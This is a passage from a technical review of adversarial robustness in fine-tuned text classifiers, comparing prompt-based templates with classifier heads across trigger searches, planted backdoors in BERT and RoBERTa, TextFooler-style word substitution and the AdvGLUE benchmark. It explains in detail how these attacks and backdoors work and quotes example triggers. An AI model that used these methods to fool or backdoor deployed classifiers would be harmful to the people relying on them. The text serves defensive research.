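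But the same attack worked much better on some image classifiers. On VGGNet, an image-recognition network, it reached 92% for one label and between 4% and 49% for the other five. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the input, since an attacker can change pixel values by any small amount but can only choose text tokens from the vocabulary.

Later work on images makes the same point more strongly. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, some by tuning all the weights and others by tuning only the new layers. Their "backbone attack" has nearly the same objective as the [CLS] control. It alters an image so that the backbone's representation moves away from the original, without any knowledge of the head:

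$$\mathcal{L}(x,\tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Arakelyan and colleagues' attack was nearly as successful as attacks with full access to the finished classifier, whether or not the owner had tuned all the weights. It also beat an attack that queries the classifier, though that one had only ten queries per image. An attack whose objective ignores the head can therefore succeed. The direction in which the attacker moves the representation matters less if the attacker can move it far enough. However, this attack adapts the change to each image, which a universal trigger can't do.

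They also tried attacks prepared on substitute classifiers built from the same backbone. These were much less effective when the target's owner had trained all the weights instead of only the last layers. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' view that full fine-tuning can weaken an attack prepared on another model, though here full fine-tuning did not stop the attack on the backbone itself.

Attacks built from a public image backbone have since become a research topic. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) looks for a single pattern that causes errors on many images and in many classifiers built on the backbone. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) also tries to force a chosen wrong answer, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) looks for a defence that one backbone can pass on to many tasks. *What Makes Adversarial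 Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that shared pretraining strongly affects whether an attack transfers, and warns that a low success rate may mean the source and target models are poorly matched, not that the target is robust. This warning applies to the [CLS] control.

### Planted backdoors survive under a head

The main experiment in *Red Alarm* shows that fine-tuning with a head does not erase everything in the backbone. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT and RoBERTa with six rare tokens as triggers, using the method that Xu and colleagues later adapted to the vector at [MASK]. They then fine-tuned both models with heads on the full training sets. The table compares this backdoor in BERT with the Softmax Attack. The last column gives the result when the researchers reset BERT's pooler to random weights before fine-tuning. The pooler is a pretrained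 dense layer that processes the [CLS] vector before it reaches the head.

| Target label | Search on clean backbone | Planted backdoor | Backdoor, pooler reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 13.0% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Negative review | 6.3% | 93.0% | 7.2% |
| Toxic post | 8.5% | 99.9% | 26.6% |
| Harmless post | 30.4% | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| Spam | 1.8% | 99.2% | 26.7% |
| Not spam | 1.1% | 92.5% | 1.9% |

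The planted tokens worked almost every time, with success rates of 97% to 100% on RoBERTa, and the classifiers' scores on ordinary text hardly changed. Classifier heads are therefore about as vulnerable to this kind of tampering as the template classifiers that Xu and colleagues attacked with 99.5% success.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, the same token could lead to a "positive" prediction in one run and a "negative" prediction in another. The backbone kept producing a distinctive vector for the token, but the label assigned to that vector depended on the random head.

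This makes it hard to accept that head fine-tuning protects a classifier just by moving the [CLS] vector. Fine-tuning mostly changes the response to text like the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by planting tokens of varying rarity. Those that occurred in the fine-tuning data lost much of their effect, with an average success rate below 20% on the spam task, while those unlike anything in the data kept theirs. A phrase such as "Videos Loading Replay" is unlikely to occur in 32 sentences from film reviews, so any strong effect it had on the backbone's [CLS] vector might well largely survive. The failure of the [CLS] control is easier to explain if the search found no phrase with a strong effect on that vector.

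The last column supports a different version of the protection argument. Resetting one dense layer lowered the backdoor's average success rate from 96% to 33% without hurting performance on ordinary text. RoBERTa's usual head places a new, random dense layer in the same position. Raman and colleagues blame these random weights for the vulnerability of heads to word substitution, but the weights may also block some of the weaknesses that a backbone would otherwise pass on. This is an inference from a single backdoor in BERT, and resetting the last layer of VGGNet gave almost no protection.

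Higher learning rates also weakened the backdoor but lowered accuracy somewhat. Pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary text, cut the success rate to 13% or less on five of the six labels.

### Triggers searched on the finished classifier

An attacker who has the finished classifier does not need to rely on weaknesses inherited from the pretrained model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) ran a gradient search, later borrowed by Xu and colleagues, on models already trained for a task, so the search could target the wrong label directly. For a sentiment classifier, it found the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed before them. The researchers had excluded sentiment words from the search, so the phrase does not work by explicitly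 criticizing the film.

In SNLI's entailment pairs, the second sentence follows from the first. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence lowered three models' accuracy on these pairs from about 90% to below 1%, though the search that found the word had used only two of the models. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction. They also picked words by their association with that label, without a search. Two of these, "no" and "tv", reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.3% and 1.5%.

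A weakness of this kind comes from the task's data, not the backbone, so a template classifier trained on the same data could learn the same shortcut. The result therefore does not favour either method. The models were also older designs with an ordinary output layer, not BERT or RoBERTa with a head. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) reports the same kind of search on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to check claims against evidence. The triggers it found fooled the model on many inputs, but the strongest were often words like "not" and "nowhere". Adding these to a claim can change its meaning, so some of the apparent errors may be correct answers.

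Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, showed that such an attacker may not need the target's backbone. They searched for natural-sounding triggers on an LSTM (an older, smaller kind of network) trained on SST, then tried them on a classifier built on BERT, presumably with the usual head. Its accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones, from above 90% on both. They did not test random phrases, and one of the triggers for negative reviews contains the words "deeply affected", which could sway a human reader too. Still, a 51-point drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that heads are generally immune to fixed phrases. The attacker's knowledge of the task, which Xu and colleagues deliberately withheld, seems to explain much of the difference.

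### From one classifier to the next

Developers often fine-tune a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied ten such pairs from Hugging Face, using six attacks and English reviews from four datasets. In the eight pairs with a BERT-type architecture, the attack success rate was on average 16.8 points higher for the second model than for the first. In the two pairs built on Electra, another pretrained model, it was lower for the second model. On average, 78.6% of the adversarial samples that worked against the first model also worked against the second.

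Without a baseline from an unrelated model, the last figure can't show how much of the overlap is inherited through shared weights, because some texts are easy to attack on any classifier. The ten pairs also include classifiers for Japanese sentiment, Spanish-language harassment and suicidal posts, and these models' errors on English film reviews reveal little about their normal use.

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, ran a more controlled experiment. They fine-tuned some models directly on 600 examples of a target task, such as detecting gender bias, and trained others on 12,000 examples of a related task before fine-tuning them the same way. They attacked both groups with word substitutions. The extra stage raised the attack success rate in every training sequence they tried for the smaller RoBERTa model, and in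 92% of sequences for BERT. Averaged over the attacks and sequences, BERT's attack success rate on gender bias rose from 43.6% to 55.8%, even though its clean accuracy improved by a point.

Larger models were usually affected less, but RoBERTa-large, the model in the [CLS] control, had both the largest relative increase in the study, from 35.5% to 47.4% on political bias, and a decrease on gender bias. The earlier training evidently had effects that 600 new examples did not remove. But each attack searched from scratch for substitutions against the finished classifier, so the experiment measures a change in overall robustness and does not test whether a particular weakness carried over from one model to the next.

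## Word-substitution attacks on the fine-tuned model

Prompt-based fine-tuning is more robust than classifier-head fine-tuning when the attacker can query the fine-tuned model and reword each input separately. Raman and colleagues ran four attacks of this kind on classifiers trained on full datasets, and MVP, their version of prompt-based fine-tuning, outperformed the classifier head in every test. In contrast, templates appear riskier than classifier heads under attacks prepared on the backbone alone.

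### How TextFooler changes a prediction

Jin and colleagues give an example from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler first looks for the words that matter most to the classifier. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened sentence and records how far the confidence in the correct class falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

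TextFooler measures a word's importance by deleting it from the sentence and calculating how much the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. Suppose the classifier is 97% confident that a negative sentence is negative, but only 80% confident once "contrived" is deleted. The importance of "contrived" is then 0.17. If deleting a word changes the prediction, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the wrong class. It then sorts the words by importance and removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list.

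It then works down the list, and for each word:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model, a sentence encoder, to measure how similar the sentence still is. Candidates below a threshold drop out.
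4. It submits each surviving version to the classifier. If any of them changes the prediction, the attack has succeeded, and TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

In the example, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully", and the classifier, an LSTM, changed its answer to positive.

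The attack is much weaker without the ranking. With it, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 12.5%. When Jin and colleagues instead replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, accuracy was still 80.8%. Both the ranking and the choice of replacements rely on small changes in the classifier's confidence, so anything that hides those changes will weaken the attack.

### The other three attacks

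*TextBugger* (2018) presents a broader attack, with one version for attackers who can see the model's weights and one for those who can't. The attack worked against online text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Raman and colleagues use only its word-substitution part, which tries five neighbours for each word instead of 50 and doesn't check the part of speech.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacement words from a language model instead of a list of neighbours. It ranks the words by importance, masking them one at a time, then uses an ordinary BERT to predict which words would fit each position. It leaves the original word visible during prediction, because "I like the [MASK]" doesn't show whether the masked word was "cat" or "dog". The replacements fit their context better than TextFooler's, but they may not mean the same as the words they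 replace.

The fourth attack misspells words. Attacks of this type change characters so that the model no longer recognises a word but a human reader can easily correct it (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*).

### Results on RoBERTa

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller RoBERTa model, on the full training sets of SST-2, AG News and BoolQ. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. They trained every classifier three times with different random seeds and attacked it on 1,000 test inputs. The attacker could change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item and up to 10% in an input from the other two datasets.

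The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show the same two methods after adversarial training, which is discussed below.

| Dataset | Attack | Head | MVP | Head, adversarial training | MVP, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| | TextFooler | 40.2 | 46.9 | 44.0 | 53.8 |
| | TextBugger | 65.4 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 71.7 |
| | BERT-Attack | 70.3 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 |
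| | Misspellings | 45.2 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 54.9 |
| AG News | None | 94.5 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| | TextFooler | 42.9 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 62.7 |
| | TextBugger | 61.8 | 68.7 | 65.6 | 75.3 |
| | BERT-Attack | 79.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 88.2 |
| | Misspellings | 76.8 | 82.7 | 78.6 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | None | 80.6 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| | TextFooler | 28.2 | 42.9 | 39.0 | 52.2 |
| | TextBugger | 38.3 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 56.7 |
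| | BERT-Attack | 48.1 | 61.5 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| | Misspellings | 42.9 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 59.7 |

Without adversarial training, MVP had higher robust accuracy than classifier-head fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons, by 8 points on average. The gain ranged from 4.4 points on SST-2 under TextBugger to 14.7 on BoolQ under TextFooler, and exceeded the variation between training runs. The choice of metric doesn't affect the comparison, because clean accuracy was nearly the same for both methods. On BoolQ, TextFooler overturned 65% of the classifier head's correct answers and 48% of MVP's.

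MVP was still easy to fool. Its accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler was 42.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes/no task. MVP also averages predictions from four templates, an advantage that isn't inherent to using templates, but about half of its 14.7-point gain remained with a single template.

The absolute figures depend heavily on the query limits Raman and colleagues set for the attacker. They stopped BERT-Attack after 100 queries per input and the misspelling attack after 300, because both are slow. In Li and colleagues' own tests, BERT-Attack used an average of 213 queries on AG News and left a BERT classifier with 10.6% accuracy. In Raman and colleagues' tests, BERT with a classifier head kept 78.1% accuracy on the same dataset. Their BERT-Attack results therefore compare how well the two methods withstand a short search, but are poor estimates of how either would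 do against a longer one.

### Other datasets and BERT

The advantage also appeared on two more datasets: MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and DBPedia, which has 14 topics. Raman and colleagues also repeated the first three tests with BERT-base. Averaged over the four attacks, MVP gained the following number of points over the head:

| Dataset | RoBERTa-base | BERT-base |
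|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| AG News | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| BoolQ | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| MRPC | 5.8 | – |
| DBPedia | 9.7 | – |

BERT's head lacks the randomly initialized dense layer that RoBERTa's has, yet MVP still gained more than six points on average with BERT. The dense layer therefore can't account for MVP's whole advantage, although it may explain why the gain on BoolQ was larger with RoBERTa.

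### Robustness at equal clean accuracy

A classifier that is more accurate on clean text might also be harder to fool. To control for this, Raman and colleagues trained models with both methods on random samples of AG News and BoolQ, from 0.05% to 10% of the training set, and compared models with the same clean accuracy. MVP, the prompt-based method, had higher robust accuracy on both datasets.

MVP also needed much less data: with 5% of AG News, or about 6,000 articles, it was roughly as robust as a head trained on all 120,000. The smallest sample had 60 articles, close to the 64 that Xu and colleagues used when universal triggers fooled their template classifiers on this dataset. At that size, MVP did well, while the head had barely learned the task. So the amount of training data is unlikely to be the only reason the two groups rank the methods differently. The type of attack, or some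 other difference in their set-ups, probably matters too.

### Comparison with adversarial training

The standard defence against these attacks is to train on altered inputs. Running TextFooler on every training example is slow, so many methods alter the input vectors instead. The version in the table above moves each vector a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. With MVP, it does not change the vectors of the template's words.

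Plain MVP beat the adversarially trained head in all 12 comparisons. Raman and colleagues also tested three more elaborate defences for classifier heads and report that MVP beat the state of the art by 3.5 points on average, which matches its margin over InfoBERT, one of the three. Against the best adversarially trained head for each attack and dataset, the average margin falls to 2.7 points, and on SST-2 with misspellings it is only 0.1. MVP is therefore about as good as these defences or slightly better. It also trains faster, taking about twice as long as an ordinary head, compared with five to ten times as long for earlier defences.

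Adversarial training also raised MVP's robust accuracy by an average of 6.4 points, compared with 4.9 for classifier-head fine-tuning, which widened MVP's lead from 8.1 to 9.6 points. This suggests that templates and adversarial training fix different weaknesses, since the lead should have narrowed if they fixed the same one.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

If TextFooler turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier that changes its prediction is correct, but the test counts the change as an error.

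Jin and colleagues had judges label 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The labels matched the originals for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. But when Morris and colleagues later asked people directly whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, the average rating was 3.28 out of 5, below the researchers' minimum of 4 ("agree"). In one example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

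Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher verdict. They showed crowdworkers single substitutions in context. For TextFooler, only 24% scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning was the same. They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable:

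$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

Here *p(i)* is the share of attacks that change *i* words, and *q* is the chance that one substitution is acceptable. When *q* is 0.24, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and fewer than 2% of BERT-Attack's are valid.

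The lists of candidate words help to explain such low figures. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced. According to the dictionary database WordNet, on average 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, one was a synonym in a different sense, and 27 had no listed relation to the original word. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer synonyms. These counts are from before filtering, so TextFooler's final choices should be better, but Chiang and Lee also found that the usual filters let many bad substitutions through.

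In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge short reviews. Participants correctly labelled 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 88.8% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they thought a computer program had written 61.5% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

The studies differ mainly in what they tested. Changing "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction", another of TextFooler's substitutions, alters the meaning and sounds odd, but few readers would take it for a complaint. A sentiment classifier only has to get the label right, so whether readers still label the text correctly is the more relevant test for comparing two classifiers. TextFooler does reasonably well on this test. BERT-Attack does worse, with 71.1% of its texts labelled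 correctly. Raman and colleagues' TextFooler results on SST-2 are therefore more trustworthy than their BERT-Attack results. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues studied only sentiment, and a changed word in a BoolQ passage may change the fact the question is about.

### The human study on BoolQ

For their own check on BoolQ, Raman and colleagues gave machine-learning graduate students 250 texts, of which 167 were successful TextFooler attacks and 83 were unaltered.

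| | Unaltered texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 74% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 75% |
| Judged to be altered | 6% | 29% |

"Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust" reports that 47% of the altered texts were either easy to detect or no longer had their original label, and concludes that MVP may be more robust than its scores suggest. The 47% probably overstates the problem. If it includes every altered text that a student mislabeled, the same method would flag up to 21% of the unaltered texts, because students mislabeled 15% of those and judged 6% to be altered.

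As a rough correction, if students misjudge 15% of texts whether or not someone has altered them, a fall from 85% to 74% means that the correct answer changed in about one in six altered texts. The sample is small, so the 11-point fall could be off by about ten points in either direction from sampling error alone.

The students saw only altered texts that had fooled the adversarially trained version of MVP, and none that had fooled a classifier head. The study therefore cannot show whether invalid texts lower one method's measured robustness more than the other's.

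Invalid attacks could explain the whole gap only if they were much more common against the head than against MVP. If one in six successful attacks on BoolQ were invalid for each method, counting those inputs as correctly classified would raise the head's accuracy under TextFooler from 28% to 36% and MVP's from 43% to 49%, leaving a gap of almost 13 points. To close the gap completely, about 40% of the successful attacks on the head would have to be invalid, against 16% for MVP. There is no obvious reason to expect such a difference. Attacks have to change more words to fool a more robust classifier, as Jin and colleagues saw with BERT, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and whether people still chose the correct label.

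A better test would use the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built. Raman and colleagues did not run it, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if nearly every altered text were valid.

### Training differences and misleading confidence scores

Raman and colleagues also trained the two methods with different batch sizes, using 8 examples for MVP and 32 for the classifier head at the same learning rate. MVP's weights were therefore updated four times as often in each pass through the data. They don't report results for a head trained with batches of 8, so part of MVP's gain could come from the batch size rather than the template.

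Confidence scores could also distort the comparison. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, made a classifier look far more robust without changing any of its predictions on a given text. They divided its class scores by a small number *T* before applying the softmax:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_c / T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i / T)}$$

Here *l* stands for the class scores. A small *T* pushes the winning class's probability towards 1. The order of the classes stays the same, but replacing a word barely changes the confidence, so TextFooler can't use those changes to find promising replacements. On a set of film reviews, this raised a DeBERTa classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, although its average confidence on unaltered text rose only from 97.1% to 99.98%. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when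 the attacker rescaled the scores.

Raman and colleagues report neither confidence levels nor a test with rescaled scores. MVP's more frequent updates might have made it more confident than the head, although averaging over four templates could have made it less so. The results across attacks give some evidence against overconfidence as the explanation for MVP's gains. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, overconfidence added 37 points under TextFooler but only 6 under BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, takes its replacements from BERT. MVP's average gain on RoBERTa was about the same under TextFooler (10 points) and BERT-Attack (9 points).

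### Stronger attacks

Unlike the searches for universal triggers, none of the four attacks uses gradients to choose replacements. Raman and colleagues didn't test universal triggers, so their results don't contradict those of Xu and colleagues. A template classifier could resist a synonym search and still fail when someone inserts the trigger "Videos Loading Replay".

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) shows why a gradient attack would be worth running. It tests retrievers, the models search engines use to score how well a passage matches a query. Against an undefended retriever, a simple word-swapping search succeeded 99.7% of the time and took 63 steps on average, while gradient-guided swaps succeeded every time in 16 steps. Training the retriever against the simple search cut that attack's success rate to 78%, but gradient-guided swaps still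 succeeded every time. A model that resists a weak search may therefore still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Retrievers are not classifiers, but MVP's advantage has so far been measured only with searches that don't use gradients.

*RL-ATTACK* (2026) similarly criticises TextFooler and BERT-Attack for taking their candidate words from an outside source and for not being explicitly optimised to exploit the weaknesses of a particular target. The paper's attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its attempts.

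Defences have improved as well. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) compares several on a DeBERTa-base classifier trained on SST-2. Under attack by TextFooler, the undefended model was 8.6% accurate, and the best defence, TTSO, raised this to 55.0%. This gain is much larger than MVP's 6.7 points on the same dataset, but the backbone was different and the undefended classifier was far less accurate under attack. No one seems to have compared MVP with these newer defences under the same limits, or independently repeated the full-data comparison between MVP and a classifier head.

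## Results on AdvGLUE, a fixed adversarial test set

AdvGLUE contains the same misleading texts for every classifier, whereas Raman and colleagues searched for new ones for each classifier they tested. On AdvGLUE, template classifiers have scored both better and worse than classifier heads, depending on the training procedure and the metric.

### Building the test set

AdvGLUE covers five tasks from GLUE, including the film-review task SST-2. In QQP, the classifier predicts whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In RTE and MNLI, it predicts whether one text follows from another, with two possible answers in RTE and three in MNLI (follows, contradicts, or neither).

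Wang and colleagues used 14 attack methods to produce the 4,978 test examples:

| Kind of change | Methods | Test examples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5 | 2,546 | "bubble" becomes "bybble" |
| Whole sentences | 5 | 1,685 | "and true is true" added at the end |
| Texts written by people or from their templates | 4 | 747 | "this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" |

The word-level methods, which include TextFooler and BERT-Attack, need a classifier to attack. Wang and colleagues used three stand-ins trained on GLUE: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the altered texts in four steps:

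1. A text had to fool all three stand-ins.
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, the researchers kept the texts closest in meaning to the originals.
3. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to agree.
4. The label they agreed on had to be the original one.

The distracting additions and the texts written by people did not go through this filter.

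Most of the rejected automatic examples never reached a human reader. Averaged over the five tasks, 55% of the word-level examples failed to fool at least one of the three stand-in models, and another 26% changed too many words. Crowdworkers saw only about 20 of every 100 examples and rejected 12 of them, or roughly 63%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that around 90% of the automatic examples change the meaning or mislead human readers, and Nookala and colleagues repeat the figure as a reason to use a fixed test set. The true share of invalid examples is unknown, because a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid.

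### Which classifiers the filter favours

The first step of the filter selects texts that exploit errors shared by BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which favours classifiers with different weak points.

Wang and colleagues respond to this concern by noting that ELECTRA, which was not a stand-in, averaged only 41.7% on AdvGLUE, below RoBERTa's 50.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ELECTRA's low average comes entirely from MNLI and RTE, where it scored between 15% and 23%, far below chance. On the other three tasks, it did at least as well as RoBERTa. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, which were not stand-ins either, beat RoBERTa by 7 to 11 points on average, even though T5 was a point less accurate than RoBERTa on clean text.

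The filter could also distort a comparison between templates and heads. The stand-in models were trained on GLUE's full training sets, presumably with ordinary classifier heads. Many AdvGLUE texts were therefore selected because they fool full-data heads, while none were selected for fooling template classifiers or classifiers trained on a few examples. This should put full-data heads at a disadvantage, especially those built on BERT or RoBERTa.

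### Five ways to train a classifier

Nookala and colleagues compared five classifiers built on ALBERT-xxlarge, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters. They report results on six tasks, counting separately the two halves of MNLI, one with the same kinds of text as the training data and one with different kinds. They trained all but the full-data classifier head on 64 examples per class, and the scores are averages over five training runs.

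Two of the five have classifier heads, one trained on the full training sets and one on the few examples. The other three use templates:

- **LM-BFF** adds demonstrations to the input. After "No reason to watch it. It was [MASK]." the model might read "A joy from start to finish. It was great." and "Dull and far too long. It was terrible." There is one demonstration per class, chosen from training examples similar to the input. At test time LM-BFF combines the predictions from different sets of demonstrations, always with the same template.
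- **PET**, in Nookala and colleagues' reduced version, combines the predictions of four models, each with its own template. It has no demonstrations, unlabelled text or final classifier head.
- **iPET** adds unlabelled text. Schick and Schütze devised it because some templates work badly and separately trained models can't learn from one another. The models label new texts for each other, train again on the larger set, and repeat. Nookala and colleagues ran three such rounds with 500 unlabelled texts, tripling the training set each time.

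iPET may have an extra advantage. Nookala and colleagues gave it two random samples of 64 examples per class, so it may have learned from up to twice as many labelled examples as the other few-shot methods.

They probably did not train the full-data head themselves. Its scores on every task match, to within rounding, those that Wang and colleagues had published for ALBERT-xxlarge.

### The ranking depends on the metric

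The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks, in percent, and the relative drop calculated from these averages.

| Method | Clean score | Adversarial score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, full data | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| Head, few-shot | 66.7 | 50.9 | 23.6 |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 37.0 |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |
| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |

(Nookala and colleagues print 66.2 for the few-shot head's clean score, which gives a drop of 23.1%, but their scores for the six tasks average 66.7. A few of their drops for single tasks also differ slightly from their scores.)

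The few-shot head is the most robust of the five by relative drop and LM-BFF the least, but their adversarial scores are almost the same, and the few-shot head's is the lowest of all. PET and iPET score six to seven points higher than the few-shot head on the adversarial set. They also have smaller drops than the full-data head, but their adversarial scores are one to two points lower.

Even that last result depends on how QQP is scored. QQP has a second official metric, F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the duplicate pairs and most of the pairs it flags are duplicates. On the adversarial QQP examples, the full-data head has an accuracy of 56.4% but an F1 of 32.4, while PET has an F1 of 55.2 and iPET 59.4. Using F1 for this task lowers the full-data head's average from 59.3 to 55.3, behind PET at 56.5 and iPET at about 58.

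Nookala and colleagues conclude that "vanilla" prompting (LM-BFF) is less robust than full fine-tuning. This conclusion rests on a difference of less than two points in the average relative drop. They write that LM-BFF did worse than the full-data head on four of the six tasks, but in their accuracy figures it did worse on three and better on three.

All five adversarial scores are also low in absolute terms. A classifier that always predicted each task's most common label would average about 54% on the AdvGLUE test set, more than the few-shot head or LM-BFF scored.

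### How a weak classifier can look robust

The few-shot head has the smallest relative drop mainly because it had little accuracy to lose. This is clearest on RTE, where it started at 56.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

| Method, on RTE | Clean score | Adversarial score | Relative drop | Share of accuracy above chance that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, full data | 88.4 | 73.0 | 17.4% | 40% |
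| Head, few-shot | 56.9 | 53.3 | 6.3% | 52% |
| LM-BFF | 78.1 | 58.8 | 24.7% | 69% |
| PET | 72.5 | 54.0 | 25.5% | 82% |
| iPET | 74.2 | 58.1 | 21.7% | 67% |

The few-shot head's drop of 6.3% is the smallest of any method on any task, yet it also has the lowest adversarial score on RTE. It had barely learned the task. The last column measures the loss against what the classifier had learned:

$$\text{adjusted drop} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

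The few-shot head lost (56.9 − 53.3)/(56.9 − 50), or 52%, of its above-chance accuracy. This figure is imprecise because the head was only seven points above chance and its scores varied by 1.6 points between runs, but it is still well above 6%.

The relative drop can be negative. For RTE, the second text does not follow from the first in 47.3% of the pairs in GLUE's development data and 59.5% of those in AdvGLUE. A classifier that always answered "does not follow" would therefore be more accurate on the adversarial examples, with a relative drop of −26%.

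The same adjustment changes the overall ranking. Chance accuracy averages 44.4% over the six tasks. The few-shot head lost 71% of its accuracy above that level, the full-data head 69%, LM-BFF 81%, and PET and iPET 63% each. The few-shot head no longer appears to have an advantage, and LM-BFF is still the worst.

Nookala and colleagues chose relative drop because they wanted to know whether a classifier's clean score reliably predicts its performance under attack. That is a sensible question for a developer who knows only the clean score, and LM-BFF's clean score is a poor guide. On SST-2, LM-BFF fell from 94.0% to 54.1% under attack, while the few-shot head fell from 85.6% to 56.2%. However, a classifier whose clean score is a better guide is not necessarily harder to fool.

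### Why PET did better than LM-BFF

Nookala and colleagues attribute PET's advantage over LM-BFF to PET's use of several templates, which MVP also combines. But PET and LM-BFF differ in other ways too. Only LM-BFF uses demonstrations, and it trained for 1,000 steps, compared with 250 for each PET model. On SST-2, LM-BFF's label words were "great" and "terrible", while PET's were "good" and "bad".

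The study does not test the simplest form of prompt-based fine-tuning, which uses a single template and no demonstrations. The extra templates may have helped PET, or the demonstrations or longer training may have hurt LM-BFF. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions about templates in general from LM-BFF's result.

iPET's gain over PET is also uncertain. It averaged less than a point more on the adversarial examples, and on QNLI it scored 57.4%, ten points below PET.

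### Number of examples and model size

Nookala and colleagues then varied the number of training examples for LM-BFF on SST-2 and the matched half of MNLI. The table gives clean and adversarial accuracy in percent.

| Examples per class | SST-2 | Relative drop | MNLI, matched | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6 → 56.5 | 39.0% | 69.1 → 49.1 | 28.9% |
| 32 | 93.2 → 55.3 | 40.7% | 75.2 → 49.9 | 33.6% |
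| 64 | 94.0 → 54.1 | 42.4% | 76.7 → 47.1 | 38.6% |
| 128 | 94.2 → 58.8 | 37.6% | 80.8 → 51.7 | 36.0% |
| 256 | 94.7 → 63.1 | 33.4% | 83.2 → 53.6 | 35.6% |

They report that more examples reduce the relative drop on both tasks. This is true from 64 examples upwards, but the drop grew between 16 and 64, and on MNLI it was still larger with 256 examples than with 16. As on RTE, the drop at 16 examples is smaller partly because the classifier also had a lower clean score.

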